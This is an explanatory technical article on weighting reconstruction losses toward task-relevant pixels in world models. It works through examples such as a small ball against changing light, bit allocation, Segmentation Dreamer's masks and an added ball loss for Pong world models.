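# Reweighting reconstruction losses toward task-relevant pixels

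## Why charging every pixel equally can lose what a task needs

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, will observe after each action, and often what reward it will get. An agent with a good world model can practise by trying actions in the model instead of on a real machine, which is cheaper and avoids damaging the machine. Many world models learn from camera images by reconstruction. The model compresses each image into a set of numbers and redraws the image from them, and a penalty called the reconstruction loss measures how much the redrawn image differs from the real one. Training reduces this penalty.

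The usual reconstruction loss weights errors in all pixels equally. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows in advance what the agent will have to do, but it can fail when the task depends on something small. A ball may cover four pixels out of four thousand, and a model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by storing the shade of the wall than by storing the ball. With reweighting, the model still reconstructs the whole image, but errors on some pixels count more than errors on others. A person or a procedure has to choose those pixels, and reweighting methods differ mainly in who or what makes that choice.

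### The parts of a world model

Several of these remedies build on Dreamer, a line of agents whose third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. An encoder network turns each image into a code, and a sequence model keeps a running summary of earlier codes and actions. The code and the summary together form the latent state, a compact set of numbers that holds what the model retains about the scene.

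The other components use all or part of the latent state. A dynamics predictor estimates the next code from the summary alone, before the next image arrives, which lets the agent roll imagined futures forward. A reward predictor estimates the reward, and a decoder turns the latent state back into an image. The networks that choose actions and evaluate outcomes take latent states as input, not decoded images, so the decoder's role is to shape the latent state during training. The agent cannot act on information that the latent state leaves out.

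Training adjusts all these parts together to lower a sum of losses. The reconstruction loss and the reward loss (the penalty for wrong predictions of reward) tend to add information to the latent state, while two other terms tend to remove it. Both of these terms measure the gap between the code that the encoder produces from an image and the code that the dynamics predictor predicted, which is roughly the information that the image adds to the model's prediction. One term trains the dynamics predictor to predict the code better. The other, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce more predictable codes. In effect, training penalizes each bit of unexpected detail, although Hafner and colleagues exempt roughly the first 1.44 bits at each step.

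Earlier versions of Dreamer had to penalize the information in their representations by different amounts in different environments. Complicated scenes called for a strong penalty because they are full of detail that control does not need, while simple graphics called for a weak one because a single pixel can matter. The third version uses the same setting in every environment, but it still penalizes every bit of information equally, whether it describes the wall or the ball.

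Hafner and colleagues tested how much Dreamer relies on reconstruction by blocking either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. An image supplies thousands of numbers per step, while a reward is a single number that is often zero. Some methods drop the decoder and train the latent state by other comparisons, but Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) object in *Make the Pertinent Salient* that many of them need a great deal of experience to learn what is relevant, especially where rewards are rare. So there is a case for keeping the decoder and changing which pixels its loss emphasizes.

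### The loss and its weighted form

Write $x_i$ for the true value of pixel $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ for the decoded value. The uniform squared-error loss is

$$L = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

and the weighted loss is

$$L_w = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

The weight map has one number $w_i$ for each pixel or patch, and setting them all to 1 gives the uniform loss. Squared error follows from treating each decoded value as the centre of a bell curve with the same spread in every pixel. Under this interpretation, giving a pixel a weight of 4 assumes that its noise is half as wide as that of a pixel with weight 1. The reconstruction loss also sums over thousands of pixels, while the reward loss has a single term. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats this imbalance as a separate problem.

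An early example of what the uniform loss can miss appears in the textbook *Deep Learning*. In the chapter *Representation Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) show a camera image from a robotics task beside its reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network made up of only an encoder and a decoder. The ping-pong ball is missing from the reconstruction. The same robot could handle baseballs, which are bigger. They explain that a cause has little effect on squared error unless it changes the brightness of many pixels by a large amount. They mention two remedies then in use, training on task labels at the same time and making the latent state much larger. One pair of images can't show how common the fault is, but Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that the ball also vanishes from the images of world models trained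 on that game.

### A ball and a change of light

For example, suppose a grey image has 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two things vary independently from image to image. The room's light rises and falls, which moves 4,092 of the 4,096 pixels up and down together with a variance of 0.0025 each (a standard deviation of 0.05, barely noticeable). A white ball of 2 by 2 pixels, covering the other four, is present or absent with equal chance, which gives each of those pixels a variance of 0.25.

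A ball pixel therefore varies a hundred times as much as a background pixel. Summed over all pixels, however, the light contributes 4,092 × 0.0025, or about 10.2, and the ball contributes 4 × 0.25, or 1.

Suppose a linear autoencoder has a single latent number. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, note that the best linear encoder and decoder perform principal component analysis, so they keep the directions along which the data vary most. The images here vary in only two directions, the light and the ball. A model that stores the light has a loss of 1, one that stores the ball has a loss of 10.2, and any mixture falls in between, so the best model stores the light. It draws a constant grey patch, the average of ball and no ball, where the ball might be. It gets 4,092 of 4,096 pixels exactly right, but its pictures are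 useless to an agent that must react to the ball.

If we multiply the error on the four ball pixels by a weight $w$, storing the light leaves a loss of $w$ and storing the ball still leaves 10.2. The best choice therefore switches from the light to the ball when $w$ passes about 10.2. Any smaller weight, such as 9, gives the same latent state as a weight of 1. With a larger weight, the model stores the ball and loses the light entirely. The switch is abrupt because one latent number cannot store two independent features.

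With two latent numbers, the model stores both the light and the ball, so the loss is zero for any choice of positive weights.

Reweighting is easier in this example because the ball never moves. Suppose instead that the ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 non-overlapping squares. Every pixel is then equally likely to show the ball, so a fixed weight map can't single it out. The weights would have to change with the ball's position, which requires locating the ball in every training image. The moving ball is also much harder for a linear model to store, because its total variance of about 4 is spread over 1,023 directions, with about 0.004 in each. A nonlinear network can do far better, since two coordinates describe the position completely, but it has to learn that description during training.

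### How weights divide a limited number of bits

Real latent states have limited precision. Dreamer's codes are discrete, and the penalty on information discourages the encoder from using all of them. So it is more realistic to ask how many bits each feature gets than whether it gets its own number.

Information theory has an exact answer for the idealised case where the features are independent and Gaussian and the coding is optimal. *SPECTRA*, a 2026 paper on compressing the working memory of language models, traces the unweighted rule to Huang and Schultheiss in 1963. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (2026) derives the weighted version.

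Let feature $i$ have variance $\nu_i$ and weight $w_i$. Storing it with $r_i$ bits leaves a squared error of $\nu_i\,2^{-2r_i}$, so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter. One then looks for the allocation that minimises the weighted error plus a fixed price per bit. At the optimum all the features that get any bits have the same weighted error left over. If one of them had more left than another, shifting a sliver of a bit towards it would lower the total. Call that common remainder the threshold $\theta$. A feature whose weighted variance lies below $\theta$ is not worth storing at all, and the rest follow from the error formula:

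$$r_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{w_i\,\nu_i}{\theta}\right).$$

The threshold falls as more bits become available. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) states that with equal weights and a very small budget, only the feature with the largest variance gets any bits. This is the ball's situation in the example with one latent number.

At a fixed threshold, multiplying the weight of an already active feature by 4 gives it half of log₂ 4, or one more bit. Multiplying the weight by 16 adds two bits, and multiplying it by 64 adds three. If the total number of bits is fixed instead, raising one weight raises the threshold, so the other active features lose the bits that the favoured one gains. With $K$ features active before and after, a fourfold weight adds $1 - 1/K$ of a bit to the favoured feature and removes $1/K$ of a bit from each of the others.

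If we treat the light and the ball as Gaussian features with variances of 10.2 and 1, the rule implies that the best code misses the following shares of the ball's variance.

| Bits for the whole image | Ball weight 1 | Ball weight 4 | Ball weight 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

With one bit, a weight of 16 takes the ball from wholly missing to more than half reconstructed, but the unexplained share of the light rises from 25% to about 63%. With ten bits, the ball is almost perfect at any of these weights, and reweighting only reduces the remaining error of a fraction of a percent.

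The derivation assumes independent Gaussian features, which is a strong idealisation. A ball that is either present or absent is not Gaussian, and one bit stores it exactly. Features in a neural network also share parameters, so changing one weight affects the other features. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation* therefore uses the derivation only to predict a direction: more weight should mean less error and more bits where the feature is active. World models call for the same caution, because nobody can list their independent features and variances.

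### When there is room for everything

The bottom row of the table reflects something more general. Suppose a model has ample capacity and knows some information $s$ about a scene, and consider one pixel $x$ with weight $w$. The prediction that minimises the expected weighted squared error is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{E[w\,x \mid s]}{E[w \mid s]}.$$

If the weight is constant, or depends only on the information $s$ used for the prediction, it comes out of both expectations and cancels. The best prediction is then $E[x \mid s]$, the plain average of the possible values, just as it is under the uniform loss. So with enough capacity in the latent state and the decoder, and enough training, any such positive weights lead to the same predictions as no weights.

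The cancellation fails if the weight depends on a part of the target that the model cannot predict. Suppose that, given the past, a ball is equally likely to land in any of ten places. Under the uniform loss, the best prediction shows a faint ball in every place, at a tenth of full brightness. If the weight is instead 10 where the ball lands and 1 elsewhere, the best prediction for each place becomes 10 × 0.1 divided by (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 0.53, so the model draws ten balls at about half brightness.

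Any method that finds an object in the true next frame and raises the weight there has this side effect to some degree. It may even help, because a policy might detect a brighter ghost more easily. But the predicted image no longer shows the average outcome, and an agent that treats brightness as probability would overestimate its chances of meeting a ball. The effect is small when the model reconstructs an image its encoder has just received, because little about the target is unknown. It matters more when the model predicts future frames.

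Outside that case, weights matter because capacity is scarce or because training stops before the model has learned everything. To see the second reason, suppose plain gradient descent adjusts one coefficient for the light and one for the ball. Each step removes a fraction of each feature's remaining error, and that fraction is proportional to the feature's weight times its variance. With equal weights, a step that removes 2% of the ball's remaining error removes about 20% of the light's. The light is then within 1% of its final value after about 20 steps, and the ball after about 230. Giving the ball a weight of 10 would cut its time to about 20 steps too. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps, as Dreamer's does, probably reduce this gap without closing it.

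Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order of learning in deep autoencoders. The directions with the most pixel variance came first, and the low-variance directions, which carry most of the information needed for classification, came last. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, a classifier given only the directions holding 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the lowest-variance directions, holding about 20% of the variance, reached 55%. Backgrounds made the mismatch between reconstruction and classification worse. For images without backgrounds, a small latent state was enough for both.

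On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, their autoencoders with the same reconstruction error gave classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%. So a low total error in a world model's pictures doesn't show that the model has kept what its task needs. Their experiments concern naming objects in photographs, though, and an agent that has to catch a ball may need quite different features.

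Larger models should weaken the case for reweighting, though perhaps more slowly than their parameter counts suggest, because a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can still pass each image through a narrow latent state. Dreamer 4, the large successor to earlier Dreamer models presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), first trains a network to compress video frames into a low-dimensional representation, then freezes that network and trains the dynamics on its output. The second stage cannot recover detail that the first discards. Sometimes the latent state is narrow by design. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) works with states of only a few degrees of freedom and images of tens of thousands of pixels, and treats reconstructing every pixel accurately as neither achievable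 nor necessary.

### Mean-one weights and the weight floor

When the bit budget is fixed, only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every weight also doubles the threshold, so each feature gets as many bits as before. A world model has no fixed bit budget. It minimizes the sum of an image loss, a reward loss and a penalty on information. If every weight in the image loss doubles while the penalty's coefficient stays the same, each active feature gains half a bit, and the reward loss counts for less relative to the image loss.

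This makes experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher multiplies the weight of the ball's pixels by 100, leaves the others at 1, and the agent improves. The model may now store the ball, or it may store more of everything because the total image loss has grown relative to the penalty on information. In the second case, changing a single global weight would have worked as well.

Mean-one weights remove most of this ambiguity. One divides every weight by the average weight, so that the map has an average of 1 and moves the penalty around without adding to the total weight. (The loss itself can still rise, if the favoured pixels happen to be those with the larger errors.) *TOGBench* (2026), a paper on generating tiny objects in aerial images, does the equivalent by dividing the weighted sum of errors by the sum of the weights. It also gives a formula for the share of the total weight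 that a favoured region receives. If the region covers a fraction $f$ of the image and gets $W$ times the weight of the rest, its share is

$$s = \frac{Wf}{Wf + (1 - f)}.$$

In the ball example, $f$ is 4 out of 4,096, or about 0.1%. At the tipping point, where $W$ is about 10.2, the ball has only about 1% of the total weight. After scaling to an average of 1, its pixels have a weight of about 10.1 and the others about 0.99. So for a very small object, a mean-one map can reverse what the model stores while barely changing the weight on each background pixel. The background is still reconstructed less well, because the single latent number now encodes the ball. At $W = 1{,}000$, the ball's four pixels would have nearly half of the total weight.

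Under the bit-allocation rule, a feature with zero weight gets no bits, however many are available. The argument that ample capacity makes weights harmless therefore fails for zero weights. Errors in a zero-weight region don't add to the loss, so the decoder can draw anything there. If the weight map gives zero weight to something important, the loss won't reveal the mistake. A weight floor, a small positive weight that every pixel keeps, guards against this. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap use a similar floor for another purpose in Dreamer 4, which gives less noisy training examples more weight, on a scale from 0.1 to 1.

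How much protection a floor gives also depends on capacity. By the bit-allocation rule, cutting a feature's weight from 1 to 0.1 removes about 1.7 bits at a given threshold. A feature that had five bits keeps more than three and is only slightly blurred, but one that had a single bit falls below the threshold and disappears despite the floor. The floor therefore protects least in low-capacity models, where reweighting can help most, and a mistake in the weight map there can erase a feature the task needs.

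### Who sets the weights

Researchers have proposed five main sources for the weights. First, a person can mark the relevant objects, as Kim and colleagues do with masks that map the pixels belonging to each chosen object. This assumes that somebody who knows the task can easily point to its relevant parts. Second, the weights can come from movement or from the effects of the agent's own actions, on the assumption that what changes or responds is worth storing. Third, they can come from the agent's policy, value estimates or goal. *Action-Guided Reachability* covers patches of the image, records how much the controller's output changes, and gives a high weight to the pixels that affect it and a low weight to the rest. Fourth, Ma and colleagues weight all pixels equally but give more weight to errors in predicted reward, so reward indirectly determines what the latent state has to contain.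 Fifth, a trained vision network can be used to compare its internal features for the real and reconstructed images, as Dreamer 4 does alongside squared error, or as an adversary that learns to tell the two images apart.

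## Letting a person mark the objects that matter

Someone who wants a robot arm to press the button on a coffee machine knows before training that the arm and the machine matter and that the people walking past behind them don't. Kim and colleagues let a person specify this with a mask for each training image, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from rewards.

A person has to draw few masks by hand, if any. A simulator already records which object each pixel belongs to. For camera images, the masks can come from segmentation models, which are large vision networks that outline objects. Kim and colleagues adapted such models to new tasks with 1, 5 or 10 labelled images, which is probably less than an hour's work for one person.

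### Extra weight, zero weight and a changed target

A mask can change the loss in three ways. They are easy to confuse because they all make the marked objects more prominent. Let $m_i$ be 1 on the marked objects and 0 elsewhere, and let $a$ be a positive number.

| Use of the mask | Loss for pixel $i$ | Cost of a wrong background |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | $(1 + a\,m_i)(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ | The ordinary cost |
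| Zero weight | $m_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ | Nothing |
| Changed target | $(m_i x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ | The ordinary cost of anything that isn't black |

A model with spare capacity still stores the whole background when the loss only adds weight to the relevant pixels, as the previous section showed. If the loss instead gives the background zero weight, or the reconstruction target is changed, using a larger model doesn't restore the original background.

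Giving the background zero weight has a weakness that changing the target avoids. Suppose the marked object is a plain white ball. With zero weight, a decoder that paints the whole picture white has no loss, so the latent state need not encode the ball's position. With the changed target, the same white picture is almost entirely wrong, because the decoder has to paint the ball white and everything else black. The changed target also removes the earlier competition between the ball and the room's light. The background is black in every target, so the light no longer varies there, and a single latent number is used for the ball without any extra weight.

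Giving an object extra weight can cause a milder form of the white-picture problem. *NV-Generate-Body* (2026), which describes a generator of three-dimensional body scans, multiplies the loss on lung tumours by as much as 150 and reports that weighting the tumour alone makes the generator draw tumours too large. The weighted-average formula in the previous section explains why. If a point near the edge has a 10% chance of being tumour, and its weight is 150 if it is tumour and 1 if it isn't, the best prediction is 15 divided by 15.9, or 94% tumour. To counter this, *NV-Generate-Body* also adds weight to three rings around the object, decreasing outwards, so that drawing past the edge is penalised more heavily too.

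Another compromise is to give background pixels a small minimum weight. In *MaRO-GS* (2026), a method for reconstructing single objects in 3D, a background weight of 0.01 worked best. Zero weight could make training less stable, and a weight of 0.1 let the background dominate again. The value of 0.01 may not carry over to learning a world model, which is a different problem.

### Segmentation Dreamer

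Kim and colleagues' agent, Segmentation Dreamer, is DreamerV3 with a different reconstruction target. The encoder still receives the full camera image, including any moving background, but the decoder has to produce that image with everything outside the mask painted black. For the decoder to do this well, the encoder has to learn to pick out the marked objects by itself, so the agent needs no masks after training.

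When a simulator supplies the masks, the method needs no further steps. Masks from a segmentation model contain errors, and because the model segments each frame separately, a leg can disappear from the mask in one frame and return in the next. When the leg is missing from the target, the loss penalises the decoder for drawing it, which pushes the encoder to discard information about the leg.

To limit the damage, Kim and colleagues add a second decoder that predicts the mask from the latent state. In their preliminary experiments, its masks had fewer of these momentary gaps. The image loss skips any pixel that the segmentation model labels as background but the second decoder labels as object (with an output above 0.9). They call this the selective loss. In the terms above, it gives those pixels zero weight and uses a changed target for all the others.

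The rule only corrects for pixels that the segmentation model wrongly leaves out, so pixels it wrongly includes still count. This seems reasonable, since an extra patch of wall wastes some capacity, while a missing leg removes something the agent needs. The second decoder's errors do not affect the latent state. When Kim and colleagues let them do so, returns fell on all six tasks they tried, in one case from 521 to 112.

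Those six tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, which simulates bodies such as a pole on a cart and a two-legged walker. Kim and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with videos of driving and trained each agent four times, for a million steps each time. Ordinary Dreamer failed on every task. On most tasks, Segmentation Dreamer with masks from the simulator roughly matched a Dreamer trained without the videos.

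They also compared it with four other methods that must learn what matters without a person marking it. DreamerPro replaces image reconstruction with a comparison against learned prototypes. RePo removes information from the latent state unless it helps predict reward. TIA splits the latent state into relevant and irrelevant parts and reconstructs the image from both. TD-MPC2 has no image decoder and learns from value estimates. DreamerPro came closest to matching its performance, but it often needed more experience and ended with lower performance.

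The clearest difference came on a version of the cart-and-pole task that gives reward only while the pole is upright. Segmentation Dreamer learned it amid the videos, and none of the four other methods did. This is good evidence that a person's knowledge helps a lot when rewards are rare. It is weaker evidence for this way of using that knowledge, because the other methods had no masks.

An ablation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing that. One variant masks the agent's input as well as the target, and another keeps the full input but never skips disputed pixels. Both variants and the original method used a segmentation model adapted with a single labelled image. The table gives average returns with standard errors.

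| Task | Segmentation Dreamer | No skipping | Input masked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 ± 75 | 719 ± 62 | 565 ± 108 |
| Cartpole Swingup, rare rewards | 521 ± 92 | 408 ± 114 | 457 ± 151 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 ± 35 | 486 ± 58 | 524 ± 37 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 ± 27 | 790 ± 51 | 689 ± 39 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 ± 97 | 415 ± 50 | 642 ± 116 |
| Walker Run | 730 ± 13 | 557 ± 51 | 589 ± 28 |

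The full method has the highest average on five of six tasks, though Kim and colleagues count only about half of the improvements as statistically significant. On the rare-reward task, a variant that also masks the input does nearly as well, within the error bars, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having masks at all. Skipping disputed pixels matters more for the cheetah and the walker, whose limbs the segmentation model often missed.

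The relevant objects in Reacher Easy are small, and one labelled image wasn't enough for the segmentation model to outline them well. Small objects are the main reason to use masks, but masks made from so few labelled images are least reliable for them. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Kim and colleagues switched to a different segmentation model with 10 labelled images. The method's advantage over its rivals was largest on the tasks with small objects, such as the coffee machine's button.

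### The ground under the cheetah

In Cheetah Run, a simulated cheetah has to run as fast as it can. Kim and colleagues marked only the cheetah's body as relevant. Even with perfect masks from the simulator, the agent fell well short of a Dreamer agent trained without distracting videos, and the gap was the largest of the six tasks.

The mask had left out the ground, which the cheetah pushes against to run. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with the ground plate marked as well, the agent learned faster and, by the end of training, had closed much of the performance gap with the Dreamer trained without distractions.

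The mistake was in the instructions, which the masks matched exactly. Specialists wrote them for a standard benchmark in which two visible things mattered, and left out one of them, the ground. The ground was always in the agent's input but black in every target, so the reconstruction loss did not train the model to store it, however large the model was. The omission didn't show up in the loss, because a model that reproduces the wrong target perfectly has a reconstruction loss of zero. A comparison with an agent trained on clean images revealed it. Someone training a robot in a real warehouse usually can't remove the distractions to make such a comparison.

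One lesson is to include any object that might matter. In this case, adding the ground helped a lot and had little downside, and Kim and colleagues recommend including task-relevant objects comprehensively. But that assumes somebody can list them all. They concede that in driving, obstacles matter but nobody can specify them explicitly in advance. The next one might be a mattress or a deer. How far any method avoids this problem is discussed later, under the specification problem. They also warn that a segmentation model can confuse a relevant object with a distractor that resembles it.

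In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) respond to the same difficulty by marking only the agent's body. They argue that listing every object an agent might touch is impractical, whereas outlining the agent is easy. Their model takes pairs of frames from videos that have no record of the controls and infers a short code for what the agent did. The loss averages the error over the agent's pixels only, so every other pixel has exactly zero weight. The model still receives the whole image, including objects such as a cup that the hand is reaching for.

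On four control tasks with moving backgrounds, policies built on these codes reached 36% to 38% of an expert's return, compared with 8% for the same model without masks. On simulated arm tasks without distractors, the masks did not help (83% of the expert's success rate with masks, 85% without). The approach suits a code that only has to describe the agent's own movement. A world model also has to predict what happens to the cup after the hand closes on it, but this approach gives the cup's pixels no weight.

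### Following a lane on a real robot

The 2025 conference version of the Segmentation Dreamer paper adds a test outside simulation. Kim and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot from Duckietown, a platform of model roads, to stay in a marked lane. They trained it in a simulator that kept varying the colours, textures, lighting, camera angle and background, so that the real track would look like one more variation. This randomisation helps the policy transfer, but it also gives a reconstructing model a lot of useless detail to store. Masks suit this setting well because the person who adds the variation knows which parts are irrelevant.

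The agents trained for 200,000 steps, then drove on the real track without further learning. At each step, an agent earned up to 1 point for progress along the lane, lost 1 point if it was more than 5 centimetres from the lane's centre, and lost 100 if it left the track. Ordinary Dreamer averaged −119.7, and a version with networks twice as wide averaged 3.9. Segmentation Dreamer averaged 106.2 when its target showed the lane in colour and 116.2 when the target showed only which region each pixel belonged to. A Dreamer trained without visual randomisation, in a photorealistic copy of the real track, had the lowest average, −172.2, apparently because the copy's brightness and hues were slightly off.

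When Kim and colleagues extended training to 500,000 steps, the wider Dreamer learned to drive in simulation, while the narrow one still struggled. This fits the earlier argument that weights matter when capacity or training time is limited. The networks in this experiment were tiny (32 units per layer in the standard version), so it was probably close to the best case for masks. The relevant objects were also easy to list in full, because the task involved lane markings and had no traffic or pedestrians that a mask could miss.

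### Strong agents with weak world models

In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues excluded Atari games from the scope of their method because in many of them it is hard to say in advance what matters. It is easy in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's return is its points minus its opponent's, so a return of −21 means it lost without scoring.

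Lu and colleagues used Pong to test how good the world models inside successful agents are. They reproduced five agents. DreamerV3 is the version of Dreamer described earlier. TWISTER and STORM are similar but predict latent states with a transformer, DIAMOND generates the next image directly by removing noise step by step, and Simulus turns images into discrete tokens and predicts those. They then froze each world model, trained a policy from scratch entirely inside it with the agent's own learning procedure, and had that policy play the real game.

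| Agent | Return of the agent | Return of a new policy from its frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents win easily at Pong, but policies trained only inside their world models all lose. Each row comes from one training run per agent, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues tested four of the designs on 26 Atari games, leaving out DIAMOND because it needs too much compute. For each design, the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games.

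This is probably partly because an agent in training keeps returning to the real game, where fresh data correct its world model in the parts of the game the current policy reaches. The model only has to be accurate in those parts, and only temporarily. Lu and colleagues checked this by freezing the world models partway through training and letting the agents continue. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, Simulus didn't, and the results for the other two were less clear. So a high score is poor evidence that the world model has stored what the game depends on.

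Lu and colleagues let an independent policy play inside the frozen models and saw some of their errors. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, reversed direction for no reason in Simulus, and interacted incorrectly with a paddle in TWISTER. STORM responded poorly to the player's actions.

### An extra loss on the ball

Lu and colleagues tried to repair the models by adding a second image loss that covers only the ball. A segmentation model finds the ball in the recorded frames. If $B$ is the set of the ball's pixels in a frame and $n$ is their number, the added loss is

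$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{\max(1, n)} \sum_{i \in B} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2,$$

and the total is the usual world-model loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{ball}}$. The denominator makes this the average error per ball pixel, and the 1 in it avoids dividing by zero when no ball is visible. The rest of the picture keeps its ordinary loss, so this is extra weight in the sense above.

How much extra weight depends on a detail that is easy to miss. Take the earlier grey image, in which a ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels. If the ordinary image loss is a mean over all pixels, each pixel has a weight of 1/4,096 in it, and the added loss gives each ball pixel another $\lambda/4$. Relative to a background pixel, a ball pixel then has a weight of

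$$\frac{1/4096 + \lambda/4}{1/4096} = 1 + 1024\,\lambda.$$

If the ordinary loss is a sum, each pixel has a weight of 1, and the same added loss raises a ball pixel's weight only to $1 + \lambda/4$.

| $\lambda$ | Ball pixel's weight, ordinary loss a mean | Ball pixel's weight, ordinary loss a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.2 | 1.0025 |
| 0.1 | 103.4 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 1,025 | 1.25 |

The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce a thousandfold weight or almost no extra weight. DreamerV3 uses a sum, so Lu and colleagues multiply its ball loss by the number of values in the image, which restores the weighting in the middle column. Anyone who copied the formula into a model with a summed loss without this step might conclude that extra weight has no effect.

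Because the ball loss is an average, its share of the total weight hardly depends on the ball's size. The share is about $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 1%, 9% and 50% for the three values of $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 is nearly the same as weighting an object in inverse proportion to its area. *DC-ControlNet* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses that rule for an image generator, weighting each foreground pixel by the total area divided by the foreground's area, so that foreground and background count about equally. The rule deliberately gives the smallest objects the most weight per pixel, but mask errors can then have a large effect on the loss. If the segmentation model marks only one pixel, and that pixel is wrong, it still gets half of the total weight.

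*TOGBench* uses a constant factor instead. In its aerial images, boxes around the objects cover about 1.5% of the grid on which the generator works, and their contents are harder to predict than the background at every noise level. Tripling the weight of these boxes raises their share of the loss only to about 4.4%, but it raised a score for how well detectors recognise the generated objects from 72.2 to 81.1 out of 100, and the objects did not look measurably worse. So modest weights can be enough, at least for a generator that receives the objects' positions as input.

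Lu and colleagues trained all five world models with and without the ball loss on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong. They then froze the models, trained the same kind of policy on the images each one generated, and scored the policies in the real game. For each model, they tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and reported the best. They also tested all three values on a second set of recordings, from a different agent. The last column below shows the gain on the second set using the $\lambda$ chosen on the first.

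| World model | Chosen $\lambda$ | Without ball loss | With ball loss | Gain | Gain of the same $\lambda$ on the second recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| TWISTER | 1 | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gains of 5.8 to 12.0 points in four designs are probably overestimates. Lu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the same real-game score that they report, so the ball loss had three chances to beat a single baseline. Even if the loss had no effect, the best of three equally noisy attempts would beat the baseline three times in four. On the second recordings, the chosen values of $\lambda$ improve the score little or not at all, although a different value improves it by 3.4 to 4.6 points for DreamerV3,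 DIAMOND and TWISTER.

There is still reason to think the ball loss has a real effect. With it, the ball stays visible and bounces off the paddle in DreamerV3's generated games, and DIAMOND and TWISTER also generate more plausible games. For DIAMOND, the added loss raises the total weight on the image by only 1%, so a general shift towards image quality can't explain the gain. For TWISTER, where $\lambda$ is 1, the added loss doubles the total weight, so such a shift could explain the gain.

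Too much weight hurt performance, and at $\lambda = 1$ the policies from DreamerV3, DIAMOND and Simulus all scored about −21, below their baselines. One possible reason is that the ball now gets half of the total weight, which leaves less for the paddles, since the mask omits them. Another is the ghost effect. With a weight of 1,025, a model that predicts the next frame minimizes its loss by drawing the ball at 91% brightness wherever it has a 1% chance of being.

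STORM didn't improve at any setting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its poor response to actions, which rendering the ball more sharply doesn't fix. Simulus's policies did improve, which is puzzling because its generated games looked no better and the ball loss affected only the part that turns images into tokens, not the part that predicts them. Lu and colleagues also note that a mask can only mark things that appear in the image, such as a ball, so it can't mark the rules of a game.

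### Predicting masks instead of colours

The second Duckietown variant, whose target showed regions without colours, suggests a more radical change of target. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) train a large video model to predict future masks instead of future photographs. They argue that manipulation depends on what the objects are, where they are and when they touch, while texture and lighting are mostly distractions.

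Training has two stages. In the first, a segmentation tool labels the robot arm and the task's objects in recorded demonstrations, and each labelled frame becomes a flat picture with one fixed colour per region. The model receives four ordinary camera frames and a written instruction, and learns to generate the flat pictures that come next. In the second stage, a network that chooses actions takes the model's internal features as input, and both train only on the demonstrated actions. At run time the robot uses its cameras and doesn't need the segmentation tool.

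Lou and colleagues tested their model on a real Franka arm, with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as pouring water and shelving a book. They report success in 67.5% of 80 trials, compared with 23.8% for GE-ACT, a policy built on a model that predicts ordinary video, and 38.8% for π0, a general robot policy built on a vision-language model. On six tasks from the simulated benchmark RLBench, the new model's success rate was 68.3%, compared with 30.8% for GE-ACT and 50.0% for the best competing method.

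These systems differ in more than their targets, so the comparisons don't show how much the masks contributed. Lou and colleagues also built two simpler variants to match existing video-predicting systems, and tested them on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. In the variant where a separate network infers actions from the predicted frames, switching from colours to masks raised average success from 67.5% to 81.0%. In the other, where the policy uses internal features, they report a rise from 87.3% to 91.8%, but the colour system's scores on the four parts of the benchmark average 91.9%, which leaves no gain. Masks may therefore help most when errors in the predicted frames directly affect the actions.

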